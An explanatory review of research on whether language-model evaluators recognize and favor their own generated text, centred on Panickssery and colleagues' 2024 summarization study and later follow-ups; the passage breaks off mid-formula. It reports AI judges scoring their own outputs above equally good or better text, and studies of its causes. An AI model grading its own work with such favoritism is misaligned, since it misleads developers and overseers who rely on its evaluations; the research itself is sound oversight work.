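# Arjun Panickssery's research on language models that recognize and favor their own outputs

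## Self-preference and self-recognition: what they are and how the paper measured them

Arjun Panickssery is an AI safety researcher and the lead author of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). He wrote it with Samuel Bowman, of New York University and the AI company Anthropic, and Shi Feng, then also at New York University. They argue that large language models (LLMs) that grade text favor their own writing because they recognize it. Panickssery did the work in MATS 5.0, the fifth round of a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. His mentors came from the NYU Alignment Research Group. The paper came out as a preprint in April 2024 and was an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2024, one of the main machine learning conferences. With Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and Jackson Kaunismaa, he later wrote *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*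 (2025), about ways to supervise models more capable than their supervisors.

### Why language models grade language models

Developers of LLMs need to know how good the text their models produce is. Paying people to read it is slow and expensive, so developers often have an LLM evaluate it instead. They show the LLM one text and ask for a score, or show it two and ask which is better. An LLM used this way is called an LLM evaluator, or LLM judge.

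Language models act as evaluators in several settings. In a model-based benchmark such as AlpacaEval, an evaluator compares the answers of competing models, and its judgments determine the ranking. In reward modeling, a model trained to predict human preferences scores another model's outputs, and those scores are used to train the other model. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, replaces part of the human feedback with a model's judgments about which answer better follows a set of written principles. In self-refinement, a model criticizes its own draft and rewrites it.

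Panickssery and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLM evaluators came close to human annotators on various tasks, at far lower cost. But the same model often writes the text and grades it. By 2023 researchers had seen GPT-4 favor its own answers in dialogue benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues had found something similar in text summarization with BERT, T5 and GPT-3.5. Those three models differ so much in ability that favoritism is hard to separate from a fair judgment of quality. Nobody had yet tried to explain why models favor their own text.

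### The two definitions

Self-preference is an LLM's tendency to favor its own outputs over texts by other LLMs or by people. Self-recognition is its ability to distinguish its own outputs from those texts. Panickssery and colleagues adopt what they call the prosaic interpretation of "self", in which a text is a model's own if the same underlying model produced it. They don't claim that the model has any notion of itself. The model evaluates the text in a new prompt, with no memory of having written it.

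A model can show self-preference without self-recognition, or the reverse. For example, a model that tends to write short summaries full of figures, and favors that style when grading, will give its own summaries high marks. Yet it may do no better than chance when shown two summaries and asked which one it wrote. Another model may habitually open its summaries with a place name and recognize them by that habit, but show no self-preference because it grades only on whether the facts match the article.

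A model can show both self-recognition and self-preference without one causing the other, so Panickssery and his colleagues trained models to recognize their own outputs better and measured how their self-preference changed. Self-preference can also be justified, because a model that writes better summaries than other models should prefer its own. The researchers collected human ratings to see how far quality could explain the scores models gave their own summaries.

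### Summaries, prompts and scores

Panickssery and his coauthors took 2,000 news articles, half from XSUM and half from CNN/DailyMail, standard datasets that pair each article with a human-written summary. They chose summarization because developers already use self-evaluation heavily for that task. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and the small, seven-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 summarize the same articles.

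The authors prompted the models for summaries that matched the form of the human ones. XSUM summaries had to be one sentence of at most 30 words, and CNN/DailyMail summaries had to be three or four lines of highlights, each under 20 words. The authors sampled at temperature zero, so a model always chose its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). They then standardized punctuation and initial capitals, and removed bullet points and openers such as "Here are some highlights from the article." Otherwise, an evaluator could have identified the human summary from its formatting alone.

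In **pairwise measurement**, the evaluator receives the article and two summaries, one it wrote and one by another model or a person. The prompt does not identify the other author. The evaluator must answer "1" or "2" when asked which summary it wrote, to measure self-recognition, or which it prefers, to measure self-preference.

An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the authors could measure the model's confidence in picking its own summary, not just which summary it picked. They took the probabilities of "1" and "2" and divided the one for the model's own summary by their sum. If the model's own summary comes first, and "1" has a probability of 0.6 and "2" of 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

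LLMs also have an ordering bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its position in the prompt. Panickssery and his coauthors therefore asked each question twice, with the summaries swapped, and averaged the two confidences. A model that always puts 0.9 on option "1" gives each summary 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other. The average is 0.5, the same score as a model that cannot tell the summaries apart.

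Averaging over the two orders means a model can count as leaning toward its own text even when it picks whichever summary comes first. Suppose its confidence in the first summary is 0.9 when that summary is its own and 0.7 when it is the other one. Its confidence in its own summary is then 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, for an average score of 0.6.

In **individual measurement**, the evaluator sees a single summary. For self-recognition, it answers yes or no, and its confidence is computed from the token probabilities as before. For self-preference, it rates the summary from 1 to 5, and the final score is the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability of each. If the evaluator splits its probability evenly between 3 and 4, the score is 3.5.

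To make these ratings comparable with the pairwise results, the paper normalizes them by dividing the model's rating of its own summary by the sum of its ratings for both summaries. If GPT-4 rates its own summary 3 and Llama 2's summary of the same article 2, its self-preference score is 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6. Equal ratings would give 0.5. The five-point scale limits how far the score can move from there. A 5 against a 4 gives 0.56, and even a 5 against a 1 gives only 0.83. An individual self-preference score close to 0.5 can therefore reflect a real difference in ratings.

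### What the 2024 models scored

The following scores come from models that were already on the market in 2023, before any fine-tuning, and they matter now mainly as history. Panickssery and colleagues report that GPT-4 told its own summaries from those of the two other models and of people with an accuracy of 73.5%. The average pairwise scores look like this:

| Evaluator | Self-recognition, XSUM | Self-recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Self-preference, XSUM | Self-preference, CNN/DailyMail |
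|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.672 | 0.747 | 0.705 | 0.912 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.535 | 0.481 | 0.582 | 0.431 |
| Llama 2 | 0.514 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.505 |

GPT-4's two recognition scores average 0.71, slightly below its published accuracy of 73.5%, probably because the scores take into account the model's confidence in each answer, while accuracy is just the share of answers that are correct. GPT-4 chose correctly in both orders for 53.8% of XSUM pairs and 59.5% of CNN/DailyMail pairs, and its answer changed with the order for a further 31.1% and 38.3%. If each of those changes counts as one right answer and one wrong one, accuracy over both datasets is 74%, close to the published figure.

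Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 showed little ability to recognize their own summaries. "LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" states that all three models scored above 50%, but GPT-3.5 scored below that on CNN/DailyMail, and Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of either OpenAI model. Every model found human summaries the easiest to tell from its own. Panickssery and his coauthors expected recognition to get easier as the other summarizer became less similar, and were surprised that GPT-4 distinguished its summaries from Llama 2's no more easily than from GPT-3.5's. Self-preference before fine-tuning was also strong only in GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 slightly preferred summaries from other sources on CNN/DailyMail. The paper gives no significance tests for these scores.

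Ordering bias was severe. When the two summaries were swapped, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. On CNN/DailyMail, Llama 2's answer to the recognition question flipped for every pair, so its score of 0.505 there doesn't reflect any stable answers. As a check, Panickssery and his colleagues also looked only at the pairs where a model's answer stayed the same. On those pairs, GPT-4 was right 78% of the time on XSUM and 96% on CNN/DailyMail, while GPT-3.5 was right 64% of the time on XSUM and only 39% on CNN/DailyMail.

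When the evaluators saw one summary at a time, all of them were worse at recognizing their own, and only GPT-4 could still usefully distinguish between authors. GPT-4 almost always answered "no" when asked if it had written a summary. Its average confidence that it had was 0.039 for its own summaries, 0.030 for GPT-3.5's and 0.013 for people's. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer "yes", with averages above 0.7 for every source. Normalized scores hide these tendencies, because dividing GPT-4's 0.039 by the sum of 0.039 and 0.013 gives 0.75.

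One value in the paper's chart of raw confidences does not fit the other results. The chart puts GPT-4's average confidence that it wrote Llama 2's summaries at 0.195, five times the value for its own summaries. The normalized scores in the appendix instead favor GPT-4's own text, at 0.638 on XSUM and 0.619 on CNN/DailyMail. Both results could be correct, because the scores were normalized for each article before averaging, and a minority of Llama 2 summaries with very high confidence could raise the raw average. The decimal point could also be misplaced, since 0.0195 would give a normalized score of about 0.67, in line with the rest. The paper does not comment on the value, and it would be unwise to rely on it.

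### Do models recognize their own text in general?

Panickssery and colleagues cite two earlier studies as evidence against a general ability. Koo and colleagues (2023) tested LLM evaluators for cognitive biases in question answering and found less self-preference in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023) gave models pairs of ten-sentence fables and asked which one they had written. GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4, which scored under 50%. In both studies, the two models ranked in the opposite order from the summarization results, and Panickssery and colleagues concluded that the question needed tests on many more kinds of text.

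A few months later, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) ran a different test in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*. They asked ten models to write "security questions" whose answers should let a model identify itself. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose. The researchers removed answers that named a model or a company, then asked each model to pick its own answer from two, three or five candidates.

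Some models beat chance at identifying their own answers and others fell well below it, depending largely on how strong they were. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, whereas GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model that simply couldn't recognize its own answers would score 50%, so a score of 30% suggests that the model is doing something else. Davidson and colleagues concluded that models pick the answer that seems best, whoever wrote it. The overall pattern stayed the same when they asked models which answer they preferred instead of which was theirs.

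GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models in the 2024 summarization test, so if it tended to choose the better summary, it would have scored well on recognition without recognizing its own summaries. That tendency would also help explain why GPT-4's recognition and preference scores were both higher on CNN/DailyMail than on XSUM.

In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues asked ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, a yes-or-no question about whether they had written a given text. Each model judged 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words, a tenth of which were its own. Answering "no" every time would have given 90% accuracy, but the models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. In a harder version, each model had to pick the author from a list of all ten, and accuracy was between 10% and 11%, compared with 10% for random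 guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of the guesses named a model from the GPT or Claude families, which had written 40% of the texts, and only four models ever named themselves.

Bai and colleagues read this as a consistent failure of self-recognition. That seems right for the naming task, but the yes-or-no results are harder to interpret because they reflect both a model's ability to recognize its own text and its willingness to answer "yes". In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 decided to answer "no" because claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". GPT-4 in 2024 would also have appeared to fail by this measure, although its confidence in its authorship was three times as high for its own summaries as for human ones.

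*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful attempt to sort out the conflict. Shi Feng, Panickssery's co-author, also worked on it. The team tested 21 models on summaries, open-ended conversation, safety-related questions and code, and varied how they presented the question. The format mattered a great deal. In pairwise tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 scored around 80% or higher on all four kinds of text, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below chance on several. When shown one text at a time, most models scored closer to 50%. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore arose because researchers used the same name for different things they measured.

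St. Amand and colleagues also confirmed that models tend to attribute better text to themselves, and they estimated what remains once this habit no longer helps. As a yardstick of strength they used ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers from different models. They then fitted a line for each evaluator:

accuracy = slope × (evaluator's rating − rival's rating) + intercept

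The intercept is the expected accuracy against an equally strong rival. In the standard pairwise test, 21 of 23 evaluator configurations (a model with or without step-by-step reasoning) had an intercept above 0.5, and for 17 of them the whole 95% interval was above 0.5. The average intercept was 0.60. Qwen 3.0 80B had 0.78 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.75, but GPT-4.1 had only 0.53 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.54. In the test with single texts, the average was 0.54.

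That is decent evidence of an ability beyond picking the better text, though the ability is strong in a few models and slight in most. The evidence is incomplete because two models with equal overall ratings can still differ in quality on a given task, and the team did not control for the length or correctness of the answers. When they kept only pairs of models within 20 rating points of each other, some models stayed above chance in some formats, but too few samples remained for a firm conclusion.

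Yuan, Guo and colleagues tested more recent models in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026). They asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether a person or a machine had written a text, which is different from asking a model whether it wrote the text itself. Across some 233,000 judgments, models had no consistent advantage in judging their own output. A few did slightly better on it and others slightly worse. The best detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 99.2% accuracy, which leaves hardly any room for an advantage to show. The study is still evidence against the idea that a model's own text is generally easier for it to identify as machine-made.

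All these tests rely on a model's answers, but some recent work examines its internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) had models summarize 8,192 news articles and tried to use these activations to separate the summaries from human ones. Nearly every layer contained a signal that distinguished the two. However, an outside classifier made the distinction, and a model's own text against human text was already the easiest contrast in 2024. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism, in which a model checks whether a text matches what it had earlier intended to write. That could work for words within the model's own turn of a conversation, but it is less clear how it would help an evaluator that is shown an old summary in a new prompt, as in Panickssery's tests.

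*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a sign of self-recognition that appears without questioning the model. When a model that has gone through post-training (the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) continues from text it generated itself, its next-token predictions become markedly more concentrated. The same models can also report, when asked, that another party wrote part of their response, but they do this through a separate mechanism. A model may therefore register its own text without saying, when asked, that it wrote it, and a test that relies only on asking would miss this.

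## Does recognition cause the preference?

Of the three models in the 2024 study, GPT-4 was the best at recognizing its own summaries and also favored them most, but three models are too few to show that recognition causes the preference. Panickssery and colleagues base their causal claim on a training experiment, which they support with control runs, a check for reverse causation and a test with source labels. They call the result "initial evidence" and say that a full proof would need tools that did not yet exist for looking inside language models.

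### Teaching a model to recognize its own summaries

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which means they trained the finished models further on a small set of examples. Each example contained two numbered summaries of an article, one by the model itself and one by a person or another model, and the model learned to output the number of its own summary. The largest runs used 500 articles from one dataset. The researchers then tested each fine-tuned model on that dataset's other 500 articles and on the dataset it had not trained on.

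These are some of the pairwise scores that Panickssery and colleagues report for GPT-3.5.

| What GPT-3.5 trained on | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Recognition, 500 XSUM articles | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Recognition, 500 CNN/DailyMail articles | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
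| Readability, CNN/DailyMail | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Length, CNN/DailyMail | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Vowel count, CNN/DailyMail | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| Always answering "1" | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Training GPT-3.5 to recognize its own outputs raised its recognition and preference scores together, including on the dataset it had not trained on. The scores fall near a straight line when plotted against each other. Across all 16 fine-tuned versions and both datasets, the two scores never differ by more than 0.10.

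The evidence from Llama 2 is much weaker. The paper states that both models exceed 90% accuracy after training on 500 examples, but Llama 2's highest recognition score after that training is 0.793. Even on pairs where it gave the same answer in both orders, it was right at most 89% of the time.

Some of the Llama 2 scores also cannot be right as printed. After training on two XSUM examples, the model has a preference score of 0.905 on CNN/DailyMail, yet according to the appendix its choice changed with the order of the summaries in 99.7% of those pairs. When a choice changes this way, the model's confidence in its own summary is above 0.5 in one order and below 0.5 in the other, so the average of the two cannot exceed 0.75. A mix-up between the two datasets would not explain the score. The linear trend therefore depends mostly on one model, GPT-3.5.

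### What the control runs rule out

Fine-tuning on tasks unrelated to self-recognition did not consistently raise GPT-3.5's preference for its own summaries, so fine-tuning as such is not the cause. For these tests, the researchers trained both models to pick the longer summary of a pair, the one with more vowels, or the more readable one by a standard formula. They also trained versions that always answered "1" or answered at random.

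The controls also fell on the same line as the recognition runs, which the authors count as evidence for their hypothesis. But this could also happen simply because a model trained on one type of question applies what it learned to the other. The recognition and preference questions share the same system message, layout and instruction to answer only "1" or "2".

The length run looks like a case of this. GPT-3.5 trained to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary chose its own only about 18% of the time, both when asked which one it wrote and when asked which one it preferred. That would happen if its own summaries were usually shorter and it picked the longer one whatever the question. The "always 1" run is a clearer case. Panickssery and colleagues explain in their summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum that this training used the recognition question. The resulting GPT-3.5 also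 gave the same answer to every preference question. According to the April 2024 preprint, some fine-tuned models even wrote only "1" and "2" when asked for a summary.

The individual measurements offer a partial check, because the model isn't choosing between two summaries. After training on 500 XSUM articles, GPT-3.5's normalized preference for its own XSUM summaries over human ones rose from 0.528 to 0.753. A habit of answering "1" or "2" could not produce that score, since a rating of 2 against a 1 gives only 0.667. Training on CNN/DailyMail, by contrast, raised GPT-3.5's individual recognition score against GPT-4 from 0.493 to 0.721, but its preference score only from 0.492 to 0.494. A strong causal link should have produced a larger change, even though the five-point scale compresses differences. Carry-over between similar questions probably explains much of the pairwise trend, but not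 all of it.

The preprint includes a further argument about controls that the conference version omits. If a model recognizes its own text by its wordiness, training the model to judge wordiness would raise both recognition and preference. Panickssery and colleagues argue that this would not count against their hypothesis, because the model uses wordiness to recognize its text. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because almost any feature that changes both scores could count as a cue for recognition.

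### Could the preference come first?

A model might identify a summary as its own because it rates the summary highly. The researchers tested one version of this idea, in which fine-tuning improves the model's writing and the better summaries are then easier to recognize. They had evaluators compare summaries from the fine-tuned models with summaries from the original models, excluding runs whose output had broken down. The average preference for the fine-tuned models' summaries was 0.46, slightly below an even 0.5, and it was above 0.51 in only 22% of the combinations of evaluator and dataset.

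Better writing does not explain the rise in recognition. The test does not show whether a model without such training identifies whichever text it prefers as its own, as Davidson and colleagues and St. Amand and colleagues found that other models do. The researchers did not fine-tune GPT-4, so its recognition could cause its preference, or its preference could cause its recognition.

### Telling the model who wrote what

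In the last experiment, the researchers named a source after each summary in the preference question, sometimes swapping the two names. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones. GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46. Both models leaned toward the summary labeled with their own name.

Swapping the labels changed little on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4 still preferred its own summaries, though its score fell from 0.94 to 0.89, and GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Llama 2 scored the same with correct and swapped labels. On CNN/DailyMail both scores were 0.97, up from 0.505 without labels, and the paper does not explain the increase.

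The labels also make it hard to separate a model's preference for itself from its response to GPT-4's reputation, and the model may not even identify itself as GPT-4. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that GPT-4o, used through OpenAI's programming interface, readily called itself Claude 2.0 when asked which version of Claude it was. They gave the model positive and negative words and had it write "GPT" or "Gemini" after each. Without information about its identity, GPT-4o showed almost no preference, with a score of 0.527 for GPT. The score was 0.943 when it was told that it was ChatGPT and 0.002, a strong preference for Gemini, when it was told that it was Gemini. The preference followed the assigned identity, but associating words is a different task from grading text.

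*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to grading and avoided model names. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. They then rated the selections one at a time, labeled either "your own selection" or "another language model". The researchers matched selections that a judge had rated alike without labels. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label, by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the selection. In a second test with research proposals, the "own" label raised ratings for novelty but lowered them for feasibility.

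This is good evidence that a model's ratings depend on who it takes the author to be. The causal claim also requires that an evaluator, given two unlabeled texts and asked only which is better, recognizes its own and that this affects its choice. This is doubtful for many models, since the ten that Bai and colleagues tested rarely named themselves as the author.

### A claim about abilities and a claim about single judgments

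Panickssery and colleagues distinguish two versions of their hypothesis. The capability-level claim is that better self-recognition makes a model favor its own text more strongly. The example-level claim is that a model prefers a particular text because it recognizes that text as its own. They defend the first claim and leave the second open, since their controls don't address it. But it is hard to see how the ability could strengthen the preference except through individual judgments, so the first claim depends on something like the second.

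Panickssery and his colleagues report how closely a model's confidence in recognizing its own outputs tracks its confidence in preferring them from pair to pair. They use Kendall's τ, which compares how two scores rank the same items and runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. For GPT-3.5 on XSUM, τ was 0.41 before fine-tuning, 0.69 after recognition training on two XSUM examples and 0.74 after training on 500. For Llama 2 on XSUM, it fell from 0.73 to 0.60 after two examples and 0.58 after 500.

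According to the paper, the correlation "does not change meaningfully" as recognition improves, which is true among the fine-tuned versions. As the number of fine-tuning examples increased from two to 500, GPT-3.5's recognition score rose from 0.631 to 0.896 while the correlation, τ, hardly changed. But τ did change between the original models and their fine-tuned versions, rising by more than half for GPT-3.5 and falling for Llama 2. GPT-3.5's increase came after only two examples, which also fits the idea that it had learned to treat the two questions as one.

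### Other reasons to favor one's own text

A commenter on the EA Forum post suggested that a model could favor its own answers without recognizing them. On this account, an evaluator grades an answer by, in effect, answering the question itself and checking whether the two answers match. Two copies of one model match more often than two different models do. Suppose one model answers "A" 80% of the time and "B" otherwise, while another picks each half of the time. Two copies of the first model agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, but the first agrees with the second in only 50%. The first model will therefore approve its own answers more often than the second's. This explanation fits a finding cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) that judges favor models that function like themselves.

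Lehr and colleagues suggest that shared style could explain the preference, since a model may simply write in the style it rewards. They call the 2024 evidence correlational, which slightly understates the fine-tuning experiment but is accurate for models without that training. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports earlier work in which rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half, so style explains much of the preference but not all of it.

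The most developed alternative is familiarity, which researchers measure as low perplexity. Perplexity expresses how surprising a text is to a model that reads it token by token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity under that model, because the model generated the text by selecting tokens to which it gave high probability.

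Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared and grouped them by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six models they could test this way favored the less surprising answer more strongly than people did. They then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that did not. At equal perplexity, most judges chose in much the same way in both groups. If that is right, models favor their own text because they favor familiar text, whoever wrote it.

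But Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of the eight models in their study. And oasst-pythia-12b, one of the four models that clearly favored familiar text, underrated its own answers compared with human judgments, although familiarity alone should have led it to overrate them.

Newer results also suggest that familiarity is not the whole explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were all highly familiar to the judge. The judge still favored its own, with a self-preference ratio of 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on a medical one, where 1 means no self-preference. The effect was stronger for outputs the judge attributed to itself, reaching 1.88 on the coding benchmark. Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity cannot explain why a label changes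 the rating of an identical text. They also found no self-preference on unlabeled selections once they controlled for quality and strictness, although each model's selections should have been familiar to it. This second argument is weaker because they inferred familiarity from how the models usually make selections.

It is also possible that the original models had no special preference for their own summaries. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated the summarization test with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and looked at cases where the judge's own summary was worse than its rival, according to GPT-5. They then replaced the judge's summary with another model's summary that had also lost to the same rival. Both judges voted for the replacement more often than for their own, by 18 to 23 percentage points. The samples were small, between 59 and 173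 cases, but they showed no favoritism toward the judge's own text that recognition could have caused.

### Changing the text and leaving the model alone

The 2024 paper proposed testing the example-level claim by altering a text so that the model no longer recognizes it and seeing whether the preference weakens. Mahbub and Feng (2025) ran this test on five models in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. The models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave their reasons, then judged pairs of answers in which only one was correct. When a model's own answer was the wrong one, recognizing it and preferring it had a correlation of 0.63.

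The researchers then replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Recognition fell, and the judges chose their own wrong answers less often. The edits probably did not make the answers worse, since judges that had not written the answers reacted much less to the same changes, and human raters found both versions equally good. Only the text changed, not the model, so carry-over from training cannot explain the result.

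The result still does not separate recognition from familiarity. The idea for the edits came from detectors that rely on how sharply a small change raises a text's perplexity for the model that wrote it. Swapping two words therefore probably made the answer less familiar to the model as well as harder for it to recognize.

In a second experiment, the judge paraphrased its competitor's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. If style were the main cue, recognition and preference should have dropped further. The familiarity explanation also predicts a further drop in preference. Instead, recognition and preference both increased. Mahbub and Feng conclude that when the styles match, the judge picks the answer it agrees with, which is close to the forum commenter's explanation. This also casts doubt on whether the recognition question measures recognition, since a judge that answers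 "mine" to whatever it agrees with is not identifying an author.

Agreement with the judge's own answer doesn't fully explain the preference either. The researchers attached the judge's reasoning to the competitor's correct choice, and the competitor's reasoning to the judge's wrong one. The three stronger models then moved toward the competitor's choice, favoring their own wording even over their own earlier answer. The two weaker models did not show this effect.

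### Evidence from inside the models

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, published six months after the preprint, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) looked for self-recognition in a model's activations. This Panickssery is Nina, not Arjun. The chat version of Llama 3 8B could tell its own text from human text, though its success came partly from differences in length. When the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, it mostly failed to tell its writing from that of other chat models. The base model, which had not gone through post-training, could barely do the task, so the ability seems to come from the chat model's experience with its own kind of output.

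To find where the model represents authorship, the researchers took the difference between its average activations on texts it had correctly claimed and on texts it had correctly disowned. Adding the resulting vector at a middle layer made the model claim practically any text as its own, and subtracting it made the model deny authorship. Removing the vector's direction from the activations cut the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. When the researchers applied the vector only to one text in a pair, the model became more likely to pick that text as its own. The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, so it may partly represent sounding like a chat assistant.

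Perplexity barely correlated with the model's authorship judgments (at most 0.16). In this model at least, recognition and familiarity are separate processes, so they are competing explanations of self-preference.

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B which XSUM summaries it preferred, a question Ackerman and Panickssery had not put to their model, and built vectors from its judgments. Their best vectors reversed 97% of the cases where the model had wrongly preferred its own summary. One of these, built without telling the model who wrote which summary, also reversed 87% of the cases where it had rightly preferred its own. This vector seems to have turned the model against its own summaries in general, as one would expect if the vector tracked authorship, though a vector for a favorite style could do the same. A more direct test would be to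 remove the authorship direction while a model compares two unlabeled texts. If recognition causes the preference, the model should then favor its own text less.

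## When is favoring one's own text a bias?

Self-preference is unjustified only if the model favors its own text when that text is no better than the alternative. To show this, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the evaluator, such as human ratings, an answer key or the verdicts of other models. They also need to know how often the evaluator misjudges texts it did not write, since a poor judge will sometimes pick its own worse text by mistake.

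Panickssery and colleagues define self-preference in their abstract as scoring one's own text above text that people consider equally good. Their experiments, however, measure how strongly a model favors its own text regardless of quality. They acknowledge this limitation, writing that a proper test would need ground-truth quality labels and that their evidence is indirect. In the April 2024 preprint, they add that their causal hypothesis does not require the preference to be unjustified. Recognition could strengthen a preference that the text's quality already justified, but that would be much less of a safety problem.

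### What human readers preferred

For the conference version, the researchers hired 20 annotators on the freelancing site Upwork, all English speakers in the United States with bachelor's degrees in the humanities. For each of 300 pairs of model-written summaries, three annotators read the article and picked the better summary. They preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, and they preferred GPT-3.5's to Llama 2's 58% of the time.

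Panickssery and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's preference scores of 0.705 on XSUM and 0.912 on CNN/DailyMail are out of proportion to these differences in quality. But those scores are averages that include comparisons with human-written summaries, which the annotators never judged and which every model favored least. If GPT-4 had always preferred its own summary to the human one with complete confidence, its average preference over the two other models would be 0.87 on CNN/DailyMail but only 0.56 on XSUM, slightly below the 60% that the annotators gave it. The annotators' judgments therefore support the conclusion for CNN/DailyMail but don't settle it for XSUM.

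Even the CNN/DailyMail gap has another possible explanation. If GPT-4's summaries were slightly better on every article, a perfectly consistent judge would choose them every time, while people with varied tastes might choose them only 60% of the time. GPT-4 also appeared much less partial when it rated summaries one at a time, scoring its own only about 4% to 15% higher than those of the other two models.

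### Two preferences that add up to more than 1

The preprint had no human ratings and relied on a different argument. If two models each compare their own summaries with the other's, and their preferences for their own add up to more than 1, they can't both be right.

Suppose models A and B each summarize the same 100 articles. A prefers its own summary for 70 of them and B prefers its own for 60, so their scores are 0.7 and 0.6. B prefers A's summary for only 40 articles, so there are at least 30 where each model prefers its own. If one summary is better in each of those pairs, one of the two models is wrong each time.

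Panickssery and colleagues report that the two models' self-preference scores added up to more than 1 for every pair. This shows that each model preferred its own summaries more often than the other model did, but not that either is biased. Suppose A's summaries are better for 70 of 100 articles and A judges all 100 correctly, while B can't tell the difference and always picks the first option. After averaging over both orders, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.5, so the sum is 1.2 even though neither favors itself. Llama 2 was close to B's case, with scores near 0.5 because its answers usually flipped with the order. Almost any preference by GPT-4 for its own summaries would therefore have taken the sum for GPT-4 and Llama 2 above 1.

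The published scores are also average confidences, not counts of choices. If A's confidence in its own summary of an article is 0.95 and B's confidence in its own is 0.3, the two add up to 1.25 even though both models prefer A's summary.

### Tasks with an answer key

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided the need for human ratings by using mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Shi Feng also worked on this study. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven rivals, including GPT-4o. The researchers then looked at the cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct and calculated two figures:

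- legitimate share = votes for the judge's own correct answers / all votes for its own answers
- harmful rate = votes for the judge's own wrong answers / all cases where its own answer was wrong

Qwen2.5-72B's legitimate share on the mathematics problems was about 97%, meaning that it was right in nearly all the cases where it voted for itself. Yet on the problems it got wrong, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be high because a strong model is seldom wrong. For example, a model might get 95 of 100 problems right and vote for itself on 93 of those, as well as on four of the five it got wrong. Its legitimate share would be 93 / 97, or 96%, and its harmful rate would be 4 / 5, or 80%.

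Strong models' self-preference in this study was therefore mostly justified. The harmful rate is harder to interpret, because a model is least able to judge the problems it gets wrong. A model that made a mistake in solving a problem may well accept the same mistake in anyone else's answer.

### Own mistakes and other models' mistakes

Swapping in another model's failed answer, as Roytburg and colleagues did with the summaries, can separate these two explanations. Their measure is

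excess = vote for own failed answer − vote for another model's failed answer

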